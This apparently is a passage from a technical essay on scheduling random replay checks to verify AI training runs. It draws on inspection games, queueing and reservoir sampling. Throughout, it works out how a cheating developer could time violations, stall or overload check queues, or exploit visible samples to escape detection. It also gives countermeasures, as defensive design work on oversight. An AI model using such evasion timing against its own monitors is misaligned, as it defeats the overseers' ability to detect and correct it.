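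The period runs from 0 to 1. The verifier has one check, which the prover can't see and which exposes any violation that has already begun. A final inspection at time 1 exposes any violation the check missed. The prover chooses when to start the violation and wants it to go undetected for as long as possible.

If the prover knows the date of the check, the verifier's best choice is halfway through the period. The prover can then go undetected for half the period, by starting either at time 0 or immediately after the check. A random date is better, and the right distribution can be derived by comparing the prover's options of starting at time t and at t + dt.

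Let h(t) be the probability density of the check. With probability h(t)dt, the check falls within that moment. By waiting, the prover lets it pass and remains undetected until the end, which gains it 1 − t. In every other case the date of discovery stays the same and the prover has merely started later, which costs it dt. It is indifferent between the two starts if

(1 − t)·h(t) = 1, so h(t) = 1/(1 − t)

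The probability that the check has taken place by time t is then ln(1/(1 − t)). This reaches 1 at t = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, so the verifier never checks later than that. A prover who starts then goes undetected until the end, a delay of 1/e, or about 0.37. The prover is indifferent among all earlier starts, so they also give an expected delay of 0.37, while later starts give less. The worst expected delay therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.37. The verifier can't reduce it further, because the prover can guarantee itself 0.37 by randomising its own start.

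To use this rule, the verifier draws a number U uniformly between 0 and 1 and checks at time 1 − e^(−U). In a run of 100,000 steps, the check would come at around step 36,800 on average and never after step 63,212 (own calculation). Avenhaus and Krieger note that continuous time is impractical for some physical inspections, since a plant may not admit inspectors at every hour. Replay facilities can work at any hour, but limiting checks to set dates would increase the worst expected delay only slightly. *On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game* (Krieger, 2008) solves the game for N possible dates. The verifier uses the first date with probability 1/N, the second with probability 1/(N − 1), and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. With four dates, the first two have probabilities 1/4 and 1/3, the third has the remaining 5/12, and the last is never used. The worst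 expected delay is 43% of the period with four dates and 37.1% with 100.

Secrecy becomes more valuable as the number of checks increases. The table combines results from Avenhaus and Krieger, and I calculated the last row from their formulas.

| Number of checks | Worst expected delay, dates known or checks visible | Worst expected delay, unseen random checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
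| 3 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.048 |

When the prover can't see the checks, the best schedule places each check at random within its own interval. With two checks in a 100,000-step run, the first falls before step 41,802 and the second between steps 41,802 and 78,591 (own calculation). A single random number determines the timing of both checks, so a prover that saw the first could work out when the second was coming.

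If the prover sees every check, random timing doesn't help the verifier in this game, and equally spaced dates are optimal. With one check, for example, the prover can either start at once and remain undetected until the check, or wait and start just after it. If the average date of the check is t, these choices give expected delays of t and 1 − t. The spread of dates around t has no effect, and the verifier does best with an average of 1/2, which it can announce.

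The delay also affects whether the prover cheats at all. In Avenhaus and Krieger's model, the prover gains d per unit of time until its cheating is discovered, then incurs a penalty. It complies if the penalty exceeds d times the worst expected delay. If cheating for a whole run were worth 100, deterring the prover would take a penalty of about 5 with ten unseen checks, or about 9 with ten visible ones (own calculation). The verifier can choose its dates without knowing the gain or the penalty, because the timing that minimises the delay is still a best choice when the prover complies.

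These results assume that a check exposes all earlier cheating, as a nuclear inspection can because missing material is still missing when inspectors next arrive. A replay exposes only cheating in the steps it repeats. An audit session that replays a random sample of all the records sealed so far comes closer to Diamond's check, though it can still miss the violation. In Avenhaus and Krieger's extension, one unseen check that misses with probability β gives a worst expected delay of e^(−(1−β)). If the session catches 63% of violations, the delay is 0.53, compared with 0.37 for a check that never misses (own calculation). Even 0.53 is optimistic for a violation that has only just begun, because few of its steps are in the records yet.

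A training run also lacks Diamond's final inspection, because nobody rechecks the whole run. Diamond's rule allows no checks after 63% of the period, which is harmless only because the final inspection catches everyone. If a verifier copied the rule for a training run, anyone could cheat in the last 37% without being caught.

### Constant risk or fixed dates?

A schedule has a constant hazard rate if the chance of a check in the next moment is always the same, whatever has happened before. For a training run, this means the verifier selects each step for checking with the same probability f, independently of all earlier selections. Even if the prover sees every selection, it can't use them to predict which later steps will go unchecked. With f = 0.001, the average gap between checked steps is 1,000 steps, and the chance that none of the next 1,000 steps is selected is 37%, whether the last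 selection was one step ago or 5,000 steps ago (own calculation).

A fixed interval of 1,000 steps has the same average but, with live checks, leaves a safe window after every check. Randomizing the time of the first check protects only the period before it.

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) examines when a regulator should nevertheless prefer fixed dates. In the model, a firm's quality is either high or low and changes at random, and more effort makes high quality more likely. Customers can't observe quality directly, so the firm's income depends on its reputation. The regulator commits to a schedule of costly inspections, each of which reveals the current quality to the public, and wants to keep the firm working hard at the lowest cost.

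If the regulator cares only about the firm's effort, a constant hazard rate requires the fewest inspections. With fixed dates, the firm has little reason to make an effort just after an inspection and a strong reason to make one just before the next. A constant rate keeps the incentive at exactly the required level throughout, so the regulator never inspects more than necessary.

Fixed inspection dates are better when the regulator mainly wants the information itself. Quality changes slowly, so a second inspection soon after the first would probably give the same result, and it is better to wait until the first result has become unreliable. Varas and colleagues cite aircraft maintenance, for which US rules require certain checks every 400 to 600 flight hours. They contrast it with restaurant hygiene, where inspectors usually come unannounced.

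When both purposes matter, the best schedule combines fixed and random timing. After each inspection, the firm gets a "holiday" of fixed length, during which it isn't inspected. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and moves the rest to a pool in which every firm faces the same constant hazard rate of inspection.

The argument for a holiday is weak for replay. Finding that step 5,000 was honest is very little evidence about step 5,001, because a prover can cheat in one and not the other. However, a wrong software setting or a defective chip may affect thousands of consecutive steps, and no one is timing it to avoid the verifier. A few checks at regular intervals would suit such lasting faults, provided they are in addition to the random ones.

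A verifier who hasn't committed to a schedule may unintentionally leave periods with no checks. *The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2025) studies an inspector who decides at every moment whether an inspection is worth its cost and inspects only to learn something. Every inspection is followed by a break. After the break, the inspector checks at random if trust started high and has been declining, or at a predictable moment if trust started low and has been recovering. Lowering the cost of inspections can even reduce the agent's effort, because excessive oversight makes the relationship less valuable to the agent. For a training run, the break is the most worrying part, since a verifier who relaxes after each clean result gives the prover a period when it is safe from checks. The verifier can remove this discretion by registering the rule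 for randomly drawing checks before training starts.

Timing can also matter because projects sometimes end before a planned inspection. If cheating makes a breakdown more likely, a cheater may never reach a late inspection, so random dates help by making some inspections early. If cheating instead delays a breakthrough that would end the project, the project lasts longer and fixed dates are better.

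Randomizing the inspection date can help when cheating makes a project likely to end sooner, as a small example shows (own calculation). Suppose an honest project has a probability of e^(−0.1t) of still running after t months. The verifier can inspect at month 10, or toss a coin to choose between month 5 and month 15. The coin toss raises the chance that it will have to inspect from 37% to 41%, which is 13% more work. If cheating doubles the rate at which the project ends, the coin toss raises the chance of catching the cheater from 13.5% to 20.9%, a 54% increase that is well worth the extra work. If cheating halves the rate, the chance of detection rises by only 3%. If cheating leaves the rate unchanged, work and detection rise in the same proportion, so neither schedule has an advantage.

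Most cheating in a training run would fall into this neutral case, because the declared number of steps fixes how long the run lasts. An exception is a state that trains secretly to reach some capability sooner and then leave the agreement. Its cheating shortens the time available for inspections, which favours random dates.

Like Diamond's game, the example assumes that one inspection reveals all earlier cheating. If an inspection reveals only cheating that is happening at that moment, the case for random timing is much stronger, because a prover who knows the date only has to behave well on that date.

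*Audit and Remediation Strategies in the Presence of Evasion Capabilities* (Wang, de Véricourt and Sun, 2024) models an agent who can interfere with the audit itself. Its examples include Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software to defeat emissions tests. A problem arises at a random time, and only the agent sees it. The agent can report it, fix it quietly, or spend money to hide it. The principal chooses when to audit and how much of the repair cost to cover if the agent reports the problem.

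Random audits are usually best here too. After each audit, the principal waits while the agent's share of the repair cost gradually rises, so that reporting early is cheaper. Once the share reaches its maximum, the principal audits after a random time with a constant hazard rate, and the cycle starts again. A predetermined schedule is best only if hiding the problem is both imperfect and expensive, and the agent can't afford to fix it alone.

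A training run with sealed records comes close to that exception, because the prover can neither quietly repair a violation in a sealed record nor hide it from an exact replay of that step. The comparison has limits. In the model of Wang and colleagues, an unrepaired problem persists until some audit finds it, while a replay of the wrong steps will never find a violation. But the comparison suggests treating the date of an audit separately from the choice of steps. A prover that has sealed its records and must keep them would gain a great deal from knowing which steps the verifier will draw, but little from knowing that the draw will happen on Friday.

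Suppose the prover seals its records every 1,000 steps, and the verifier then draws exactly one step at random from each block. Both sides know when all 100 draws in a 100,000-step run will happen, but each step still has a 0.1% chance of selection when the prover runs it, and seeing one block's draw doesn't help the prover predict the next (own calculation). The fixed quota does no harm here, unlike in Dresher's game, because the prover has finished each block before the verifier draws a step from it.

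Blocks of this size may take too much storage, since they need 20 times as much room for records awaiting the draw as 50-step blocks do. But at f = 0.001, a 50-step block should contain only a twentieth of a check on average, so the verifier can't draw the same number of steps from every block. If it spread a fixed total of 100 checks over 2,000 blocks, the prover could count the checks as they happened and work out how many were left. With short blocks, the verifier therefore has to decide independently for each step whether to check it, and accept that the number of checks will vary. In a run of 100,000 steps, it would usually draw between 80 and 120 (own calculation). It would sometimes draw several within a few hundred steps, although each check takes as long as 1,000 steps of training.

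## What happens when selected steps have to wait to be checked?

A verifier who draws each step independently will sometimes draw three steps within a few hundred steps of training. If each check takes as long as 1,000 steps, two of the three have to wait. This hardly matters when checks are fast. In *SciCheck*'s calculation, replaying 29 segments is enough to catch at least 95% of the runs in which a tenth of the records are invented, and this takes one to four seconds of computing per run for the small models tested. When checks are slow, the queue affects how soon the verifier learns of a violation, and a dishonest prover may try to make the queue longer.

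### Load and waiting time

The load u is the share of the verifier's capacity that the drawn checks use. If the verifier does one check at a time, u = fD. With D = 1,000 and f = 0.0008, the verifier draws one step in 1,250 on average and is busy 80% of the time.

If u is above 1, the verifier draws steps faster than it can check them, and the queue grows for as long as training lasts. A load of exactly 1 is also unsustainable, because every cluster of draws adds to the backlog and the facility can't make up for the time it spends idle when few steps are drawn. At that load, the backlog would average about eight check times after 100,000 steps and would keep growing (own calculation).

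Below 1, the average wait settles down. It follows from Little's law, a basic result of queueing theory: the average number of items in a queue equals the rate at which they arrive times the average time each spends there. Let W be the average wait before a check begins. A newly drawn step then finds fW others waiting on average, each of which needs a time D. With probability u it also finds a check in progress, which has D/2 left on average. So

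W = fW·D + u·D/2

Since fD = u, this gives the standard formula for random arrivals and checks of equal length:

W = uD/(2(1 − u))

With D = 1,000, a drawn step waits a long-run average of 500 steps at a load of 0.5, 2,000 at 0.8 and 9,500 at 0.95. A run of 100,000 steps starts with an empty queue, so at a load of 0.95 it would end with only about 5,500 steps' worth of unfinished checking (own calculation).

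Little's law also gives the average number of drawn records the prover has to keep. At a load of 0.8, the prover keeps each record for 2,000 steps while it waits and 1,000 while it is checked, so it holds 0.0008 × 3,000 = 2.4 records on average. For a model with 405 billion weights, the weights in those records take up about 1.9 terabytes. At a load of 0.95, the prover holds about ten records.

Extra facilities reduce the wait even though each check takes as long as before. If ten facilities share one queue and are each busy 80% of the time, a selected step waits only about 110 steps (own calculation).

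### Why drawing more steps can delay detection

Suppose a prover starts cheating and then cheats in every step. If the draws are public, it can start just after one of them. The next draw comes 1/f = D/u steps later on average and is certain to select a violation. That step waits for W and takes D to check, so the expected time from the first violation to the finished check is

T = D/u + D + uD/(2(1 − u))

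Drawing more steps reduces the first term and increases the last. The total is smallest, at 3.41D, when u = 2 − √2, or about 0.59. The table gives the values for D = 1,000 (own calculation).

| Load u | Draws per 100,000 steps | Average wait | Drawn records held | Start of cheating to finished check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50 | 500 | 0.75 | 3,500 |
| 0.59 | 59 | 720 | 1.0 | 3,410 |
| 0.80 | 80 | 2,000 | 2.4 | 4,250 |
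| 0.95 | 95 | 9,500 | 10 | 11,550 |

A verifier who raises the load from 0.59 to 0.95 therefore selects 60% more steps but takes more than three times as long to catch this cheater.

Engineers see the same effect in sensor networks. The age of information is the time since a sensor took the newest reading that has reached the control room. *Optimizing Age-of-Information in a Multi-class Queueing System* (Huang and Modiano, 2015) shows that its average peak is the sum of the interval between readings, the wait and the transmission time. With drawn steps in place of readings, that sum is T. *Age of Information* (Yates, Sun and colleagues, 2020) reports that, under a standard model of random transmission times, the average age is lowest at a load of about 0.53, which leaves the line idle almost half the time.

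The prover can delay detection by choosing when to start cheating. If it starts at a moment unrelated to the draws, Yates and colleagues' formula for equal transmission times applies, and the expected delay can be as low as 2.95D, at a load of 0.63. If the prover can see the queue, it can wait to cheat until ten check times of work are outstanding, and then no check of a new violation can finish for at least 11D (own calculation).

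A low load also has a drawback, because the verifier checks fewer steps in total. If a prover cheats in 1,000 steps and then stops, the verifier has a 45% chance of eventually catching it at a load of 0.59 and a 61% chance at 0.95 (own calculation). A verifier that needs an early warning should leave its facility idle much of the time, but one that can wait for the results should select more steps to check.

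### One draw from each block

The verifier can avoid this choice by using the schedule described earlier. It draws exactly one step from each sealed block of D steps, so every step has a 1/D chance of selection, and checks that step while the prover runs the next block. Each check ends just as the next block is ready, so no queue forms and the facility is never idle after the first block.

The expected time to catch a continuous cheater is now 2D, whenever the cheating starts. Suppose it starts when a fraction x of the current block is still to run. The block ends xD steps later, and the draw selects a violation with probability x. If it does, the check finishes after another D steps. If it doesn't, the prover has meanwhile cheated in every step of the next block, so the next draw can't miss, and its check finishes D steps later than the first. The expected time is

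xD + D + (1 − x)·D = 2D

Since x cancels out, the prover can't lengthen the expected delay by choosing when to start, and that delay is always below 3D (own calculation). With independent draws, the expected delay is at least 3.41D if the prover starts just after a draw. At the load that gives this minimum, the verifier checks only 59 steps in 100,000 instead of 100.

Block sampling is also at least as likely as independent draws to catch a violation that has already stopped. If k steps of a block are violations, block sampling selects one of them with probability k/D. Independent draws at the same rate select at least one with probability 1 − (1 − 1/D)^k, which is never higher. For 1,000 consecutive violations, the chance is at least 75% with block sampling and 63% with independent draws (own calculation).

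The research on sensors also favours regularity. *Can Determinacy Minimize Age of Information?* (2018) proves that evenly spaced readings and equal transmission times give the lowest age when a queue serves readings in order. Soysal and Ulukus (2019), in *Age of Information in G/G/1/1 Systems*, reach the same conclusion for systems that discard any reading that arrives while another is being sent.

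But the best schedule for a sensor would work badly for an auditor. Yates and colleagues show that the average age falls to 1.5D if the sensor takes a new reading as soon as the previous one arrives. A verifier that did the same would be running live checks again. It would catch a continuous cheater after 1.5D on average, but would never catch a prover that cheated only while a check was under way. Block sampling takes half a check time longer to catch a continuous cheater, but leaves no steps where the prover can cheat without risk of being caught.

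Long blocks need a lot of storage. The weights from a 1,000-step block of a 405-billion-weight model take up 810 terabytes (own calculation). With shorter blocks, the verifier has to select steps independently and accept that some will wait to be checked.

Block sampling also relies on checks of equal length. Suppose half the checks take 800 steps and half take 1,200. With blocks of 1,000 steps, the facility falls behind after a run of long checks and can't carry over the time it saves on short ones. After 100 blocks, the next drawn step waits 1,500 steps on average, and the average keeps rising. With blocks of 1,100 steps, the average wait stays about 120 steps, and the verifier makes only 9% fewer checks. With blocks of 1,200 steps, no drawn step waits (own calculation).

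Check times can vary far more than this if the prover saves checkpoints only occasionally, because each replay has to start from the last checkpoint before the selected step. The longest check may then take twice as long as the average. If steps are drawn independently, Huang and Modiano's formula gives a wait one-third longer than when all checks take the same time, or about 2,670 steps instead of 2,000 at a load of 0.8 (own calculation).

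### When the prover adds to the load

These averages assume that the prover has no influence on the queue, but it can delay checks by being slow to hand over the files for a replay or to generate a zero-knowledge proof. At a load of 0.8, if every check takes 20% longer, the load rises to 0.96 and the average wait rises from 2,000 steps to 14,400. If every check takes 25% longer, the load reaches 1 and the average wait keeps growing (own calculation).

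If the verifier has promised to investigate every odd-looking step, the prover may also be able to trigger extra checks by producing harmless oddities. One extra check every 5,000 steps is enough to raise the load from 0.8 to 1 (own calculation). The verifier can protect the random draws by reserving capacity for them and queueing the triggered checks separately.

Designers of blockchain systems face a similar problem. An optimistic rollup processes transactions away from the main Ethereum blockchain, and its results stand unless someone proves them wrong in time. *Dave* (2024) describes a procedure for settling such disputes when an adversary tries to exhaust the honest party's resources. The adversary could stall a dispute forever if there were no deadlines, or win by delaying the honest party's messages past a deadline that was too tight. The design therefore assumes a limit on the total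 delay the adversary can cause, whether all at once or in pieces, and sets the penalties for missed deadlines with that limit in mind. Some moves also require a deposit, which makes it expensive to flood the system with fake participants.

A training audit could limit the total delay too. If the prover may deliver each of 100 records an hour late, it can add 100 hours to the audit. A single allowance of five hours for the whole run would limit a dishonest prover to five hours of added delay and still give an honest one time to recover from a failed disk. Once the allowance is used up, the verifier would treat any late record as a failed check, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose for late proofs.

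The agreement could also require the prover to pause training whenever the backlog exceeds ten check times. At a load of 0.8, the backlog would exceed this limit by chance only about 1% of the time (own calculation). The pause would prevent a prover from gaining time by overloading the queue, but an honest prover would occasionally have to leave an expensive cluster idle.

### Why the verifier shouldn't drop overdue checks

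An overloaded authority often lets old cases lapse. Sychrovsky, Desai and Loebl (2023), in *Rule Enforcing Through Ordering*, report that Prague dismisses well over 100,000 minor traffic offences a year because the legal period for pursuing them runs out. If selected checks could expire the same way, a prover who learned that the verifier had selected one of its violations could avoid the check just by keeping the queue long until the deadline passed.

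Ignoring new draws while the facility is busy is no safer. At a load of 0.8, the verifier would lose 44% of its draws, and every check would again open a safe window (own calculation).

Dropping draws speeds up the detection of continuous cheating. By Huang and Modiano's formulas, a verifier who ignores draws while busy needs 3.05D at a load of 0.95, compared with 11.6D if it queues them all (own calculation). *Age of information without service preemption* (Kesidis, Konstantopoulos and Zazanis, 2021) suggests as a rule of thumb that a system should store at most one waiting message and discard the rest. This works for sensors, because a fresh reading makes an older one worthless, but checking a newer training step can't replace checking an older one. A verifier with a backlog should therefore add machines or postpone the model's release rather than remove steps from the queue.

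### Overload when several developers cheat

If a verifier has to oversee several developers, dealing with one violation can leave it less time for others. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009) illustrates this with a classroom. A teacher can deal with one child who throws a spitball, but not while also breaking up a fight and watching six other troublemakers, so each child's risk of punishment falls as more of them misbehave.

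Bassetto and Phelan (2006), in *Tax Riots*, study a government that can audit only a fixed share of households and audits only those that report a low income. If it can audit 10% of households and 10% are poor, a single liar is almost certain to be audited, but the risk falls to 10% if every household claims to be poor. Their model has an equilibrium in which everyone lies because everyone else does. This is partly because the risk of an audit falls as more households report low incomes, and partly because the best tax scheme then becomes more generous to the poor.

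This dilution doesn't affect random checks of training steps, because the number of checks doesn't depend on how many developers cheat. But more cheating does create more follow-up work, since a failed check may lead to more replays, a search for hardware faults and a dispute about the result. If this work uses the same machines as the random checks, ten simultaneous violations could delay every other result, which is another reason to reserve capacity for the random checks.

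One remedy is to announce the order in which the verifier will investigate. Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon (2022), in *Using Divide and Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, consider a government that can forcibly collect from only a few of the people who refuse to pay. If it picks them at random, either everyone pays or nobody does, depending on what each expects of the others. If it publishes an order, the people at the top pay because they know they can't escape. The government can then pursue the next in line, who therefore pay too, and so on down the list.

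The chain weakens if some people can't pay. If the government can pursue 5% of people and 20% can't pay, only people in the top quarter of the list have a reason to pay. In Chassang and colleagues' laboratory experiments, a published order worked better than random selection only when participants received updates on their current position. Among AI developers, honest faults would have the same effect as inability to pay, since each one uses up an investigation without deterring anyone. The order should apply only to follow-up investigations, because announcing whose steps will be randomly checked next would tell the other developers when they could cheat without being checked.

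A backlog may also change what developers believe about the verifier. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2025) models a firm that doesn't know whether its inspector can audit regularly. Each period without an audit makes the firm more confident that the inspector can't. After enough such periods, the firm breaks the rules even if the inspector is capable and trying as hard as it can.

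Suppose a capable inspector carries out an audit in half of all periods and a constrained inspector in a tenth, and the firm at first thinks both types are equally likely. It then expects an audit with probability 30%. After five periods without one, the firm is 95% sure that the inspector is constrained, and it expects an audit with probability 12% (own calculation). Lukyanov's result applies to particular histories and doesn't predict that a firm will reach that point. For patient firms, the number of missed audits that guarantees a violation can be very large.

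In the model, a completed audit that finds nothing restores some of the inspector's reputation, so the verifier has a reason to publish every finished check, including clean ones. With a public beacon, everyone can count how many steps the verifier has drawn, so a developer would notice if the results stopped coming.

### Early warning and the release hold

When draws are public, a prover learns that one of its violations has been selected before the verifier checks it, so a longer wait also gives it more warning. The warning averages 3,000 steps at a load of 0.8 and 10,500 at 0.95. Once the prover expects to be caught, a single penalty for the whole run no longer deters it from cheating further. It can also use the time to copy the model to another site or deploy it.

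The verifier can make the warning less informative by naming ten candidates for each check and choosing one at random only when the facility is free. The prover then knows only that a violation among the candidates has a one in ten chance of being checked. At a load of 0.8, the prover would have to hold about 17 records on average instead of 2.4 (own calculation). Block sampling reduces the warning to the 1,000 steps of the check itself.

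Neither measure stops a developer from using the model before the result is known. A release hold does, because the agreement forbids the developer to deploy or transfer the model until the verifier has checked every selected step. The agreement should also specify whether internal use counts as deployment.

Rollups already use this kind of delay. According to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025), the major ones allow about seven days for challenges, after which an unchallenged result becomes final. The period is this long mainly because an attacker with enough control over Ethereum could block challenges for a time. A training audit should instead hold the selected steps until their checks are finished, because a fixed release date would reward a prover for stalling.

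The delay a hold causes depends on the schedule. In a 90-day run of 100,000 steps with D = 1,000, one check takes about 22 hours. The table shows how long, on average, the developer of such a run would wait after the last training step (own calculation).

| Schedule | Expected checks | Average delay to release |
|---|---|---|
| One draw per block of 1,000 steps | 100 | 0.9 days |
| Independent draws, load 0.8 | 80 | 1.8 days |
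| Independent draws, load 0.95 | 95 | 5 days |
| Independent draws, load 1 | 100 | 7 days |
| All draws after the run | 100 | 90 days |

A load of 1 is acceptable here because the verifier can clear the backlog after the run ends. Independent draws also make the delay unpredictable, so it is harder for a company to plan a launch.

A week's delay is a minor problem for most developers, but a company racing a competitor might pay a good deal to avoid it. In commercial cases, a deposit like the one in *OVIG* could replace part of the hold. A contract could let the client use the model at once while the deposit stays locked until the last check is finished. That works only if money can make up for the harm. If the concern is a dangerous model that others could copy within hours of its release, the hold has to stay, and the verifier needs a way to keep the weights from leaving the building during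 the hold.

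## Should the verifier drop a check to start a newer one?

A verifier may be partway through one check when it draws another step. It can finish the old check first or switch to the new one at once. Queueing theorists call switching preemption. In preemption with loss of work, the verifier discards the unfinished check and starts from the beginning if it returns to that step. In preemption with resumption, it saves its intermediate results and later continues from the same point.

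The verifier also has to decide which step to check next when the facility becomes free. Under newest-first service, it checks the most recently drawn step instead of the one that has waited longest. It can do this with or without interrupting the check in progress.

The verifier might switch to a newer check because a newer step shows what the prover has been doing recently. Engineers have studied the same choice in sensor networks, where they try to keep the age of information low, meaning that the newest reading received is never very old.

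### When interruption keeps information fresh

*Minimizing the Age of Information through Queues* (Bedewy, Sun and Shroff, 2017) proves that interrupting for the newest reading keeps information freshest if service times are memoryless, meaning that a job's chance of finishing in the next minute is the same however long it has been running. An interrupted job has as much time left, on average, as a new one, so switching adds no delay on average and delivers a fresher reading. No other rule does better, even one that knows in advance when every reading will arrive. The result holds for any number of servers and any pattern of arrivals.

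Most jobs are not memoryless. If a job that has run for a while is nearer its end than a new one, interrupting it wastes progress. In simulations of such jobs, Bedewy and colleagues found that the age grew without bound under heavy traffic because new readings kept interrupting old ones. They recommend finishing each job and then taking the newest one waiting. This rule keeps the average age within one average service time of the lowest that any rule can achieve.

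Recomputing a training step is one of these jobs. The facility does nearly the same arithmetic for every step, so each check takes nearly the same time. If D = 1,000 and a check has been running for 900 steps, it needs only 100 more, while a new check needs 1,000.

A formula from Soysal and Ulukus shows how much interruption raises the average age when service takes a fixed time D. If readings arrive at random at an average rate λ and each one interrupts the last, the average age is e^(λD)/λ. It is lowest, at about 2.72D, when an average of one reading arrives per service time. The best average age without interruption is 1.5D. With five arrivals per service time, the average age is about 30D with interruption and 1.6D if the server ignores new arrivals while it is busy (own calculation).

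Several papers from 2026 look for a rule between always and never interrupting, in which the decision depends on how long the job has been running. *Elapsed-Service-Time-Aware Preemption for Age of Information Minimization* (Moltafet, Akar and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 distributions of service times, again with five arrivals per average service time. When the service time was fixed, the best tuned rule was never to interrupt, and always interrupting raised the average age by more than 99%. When the service time was memoryless, always interrupting lowered the average age by 41%. The reduction reached 87% for one distribution in which a job that has already run for a long time will probably run much longer.

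The middle course helps most with jobs whose chance of finishing rises and then falls as they run. *Squeezing the Most Out of Preemption for AoI Minimization* (Akar, Moltafet and colleagues, 2026) reports that interrupting only jobs that had run past a tuned time limit reduced the average age by up to 19% for one distribution of job lengths with this pattern.

*Preemption Revisited* (Liyanaarachchi, Ulukus and Akar, 2026) uses a model closer to a training run, in which time advances in steps and a new job appears at each step with a fixed probability. When jobs became more likely to finish the longer they ran, always interrupting was the worst of the four rules it compared.

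### Freshness is not detection

Fresh information about recent steps doesn't help the verifier catch a violation in an earlier step. Bedewy and colleagues similarly note that users following news feeds or share prices want the history as well as the latest update, so the system may need to deliver every message.

Freshness does matter for early warning, but the verifier can get that by changing the order of the queue, without interrupting anything. Take again the prover who starts just after a draw and then cheats in every step. Under newest-first service, the first violation drawn waits only for the check in progress, so its average wait falls to uD/2. The expected time from the first violation to the first finished check of a violation is therefore

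D/u + uD/2 + D

If the verifier draws more steps in the meantime, it takes the latest of them instead, but that step is also a violation.

If each new draw interrupts the check in progress, the first result comes only when a check runs for D steps without another draw. The average time from the first violation to that result is D/u + (e^u − 1)D/u. The table compares the rules for D = 1,000 (own calculation).

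| Treatment of a new draw | Detection time at load 0.8 | Detection time at load 0.95 | Drawn steps eventually checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, oldest first | 4,250 | 11,550 | All |
| Wait, newest first | 2,650 | 2,530 | All |
| Interrupt, resume the old check later | 2,780 | 2,720 | All |
| Interrupt, drop the old check | 2,780 | 2,720 | 45% at load 0.8, 39% at 0.95 |

Interrupting is slower than waiting, even if the verifier later resumes every check without losing work, because each new draw postpones the first result.

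Newest-first service can delay the detection of violations that have already stopped. At a load of 0.8, the average wait is still 2,000 steps, but the standard deviation of the wait rises from about 2,300 steps to 6,500 (own calculation). A selected step can therefore wait a long time in the queue while the prover knows that a check is coming. The total backlog is the same in either order, so a release hold that lasts until the queue is empty takes no longer. Newest-first service is the better choice if the verifier can act on an early result, for example by stopping the run.

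### Live checks that interrupt one another

If nobody stores records, the verifier has to start checking a step as soon as the prover has run it. If the verifier always finishes one check before starting another, the prover can cheat safely while a check is running. Dropping the old check to start a newer one removes that opportunity. After each step, the verifier starts checking that step with probability q, dropping any check already under way. The verifier must make this random choice after the step, so that the prover can't know it beforehand, but immediately after, while the data are still in memory.

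The verifier completes the check of a given step only if it selects that step and then selects none of the next D − 1 steps. The probability is

q(1 − q)^(D−1)

This peaks at about 0.37/D, when q = 1/D. With D = 1,000, the verifier completes about 37 checks in 100,000 steps, compared with 100 for a facility that works without interruption or idle time. It loses the other 63% of its capacity because the facility is idle about 37% of the time and spends about 26% of the time on checks that it later drops (own calculation).

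Starting checks more often makes the problem much worse. With q = 0.01, the verifier would start about 1,000 checks during the run and usually finish none, as the expected number completed is 0.04 (own calculation).

In return, every step is equally likely to be checked completely, whatever the prover has seen. If the prover cheats in 1,000 consecutive steps, the verifier has a 37% chance of completing a check on one of them (own calculation).

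### Keeping one waiting record

The verifier can avoid wasting this capacity if the prover can store one waiting record. It can use reservoir sampling, a standard way to choose a random item from a stream without storing the whole stream. While the facility works on one check, the record of the new block's first step goes into a waiting slot. The second step's record replaces it with probability 1/2, and in general the i-th step's record replaces whichever one is there with probability 1/i. After D steps, the facility is free and checks the record in the slot.

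Step i enters the slot with probability 1/i, and each later step j leaves it there with probability (j − 1)/j. The probability that step i is in the slot at the end of the block is therefore

1/i × i/(i + 1) × (i + 1)/(i + 2) × … × (D − 1)/D = 1/D

This holds regardless of what happened before step i, so a prover who has watched every replacement still faces a risk of 1/D at the next step. The facility never drops a check and is never idle after the first block.

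A reservoir gives the same chance of detection and the same delay as drawing one step from each sealed block of D steps, but it needs much less storage. The prover needs room for only three copies of the weights: one in the slot, one under check and one for the newest step. For a model with 405 billion weights, these copies take up about 2.4 terabytes, compared with 810 terabytes for a whole 1,000-step block (own calculation).

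This version requires a new random number after every step, and a public beacon may publish one only every few seconds. The verifier can instead handle steps in groups. Suppose the prover seals its records every 50 steps, and the m-th group in each 1,000-step block replaces the waiting record with probability 1/m. If it does, the verifier picks one of the group's 50 steps at random. A block contains 20 groups, so each step ends up in the slot with probability 1/20 × 1/50 = 1/1,000. The prover needs about 83 terabytes to store weights, nearly all of it for steps still waiting for their draw (own calculation). So even when blocks are short, the verifier doesn't have to draw each step independently and accept the resulting queue.

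The verifier has to fix the length of each block in advance. If it kept the slot open until the current check ended, a prover could stall that check for 10,000 steps and cut each step's chance of being picked to 1 in 10,000. Closing the slot every 1,000 steps and queueing the record removes this advantage.

A visible slot also shows the prover which violations have escaped. A violation that enters the slot at step 900 of a 1,000-step block has a 90% chance of still being there at the end, and the prover knows this before the check begins. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, study an opponent who sees the sample after every draw and uses it to choose the next item. In their simplest attack, the sampler keeps each item independently with a fixed probability. The opponent sends a higher number whenever the sampler keeps the last one and a lower number whenever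 it doesn't, so the sample ends up containing only the smallest numbers in the stream. The attack works almost as well against reservoir sampling. Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, warn that such attacks can badly distort estimates such as the median.

This attack can't reduce the prover's 1/D risk at each step, but it would matter if the verifier used the checked steps to estimate the size of a typical violation. Even a verifier used only to catch cheating should try to hide its choice, to give the prover less warning.

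The verifier can do this by keeping ten candidates instead of one, as with a queue. The first ten steps fill the slots. After that, under the general rule that Ben-Eliezer and Yogev describe, the i-th step enters with probability 10/i and overwrites one of the ten at random. At the end of the block, the verifier picks one of the ten to check. Each step still has a 1/1,000 chance of selection, but a violation that becomes a candidate at step 900 now has only a 9% chance of being checked. The weights in the ten records take up 8.1 terabytes (own calculation).

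### When dropping a check makes sense

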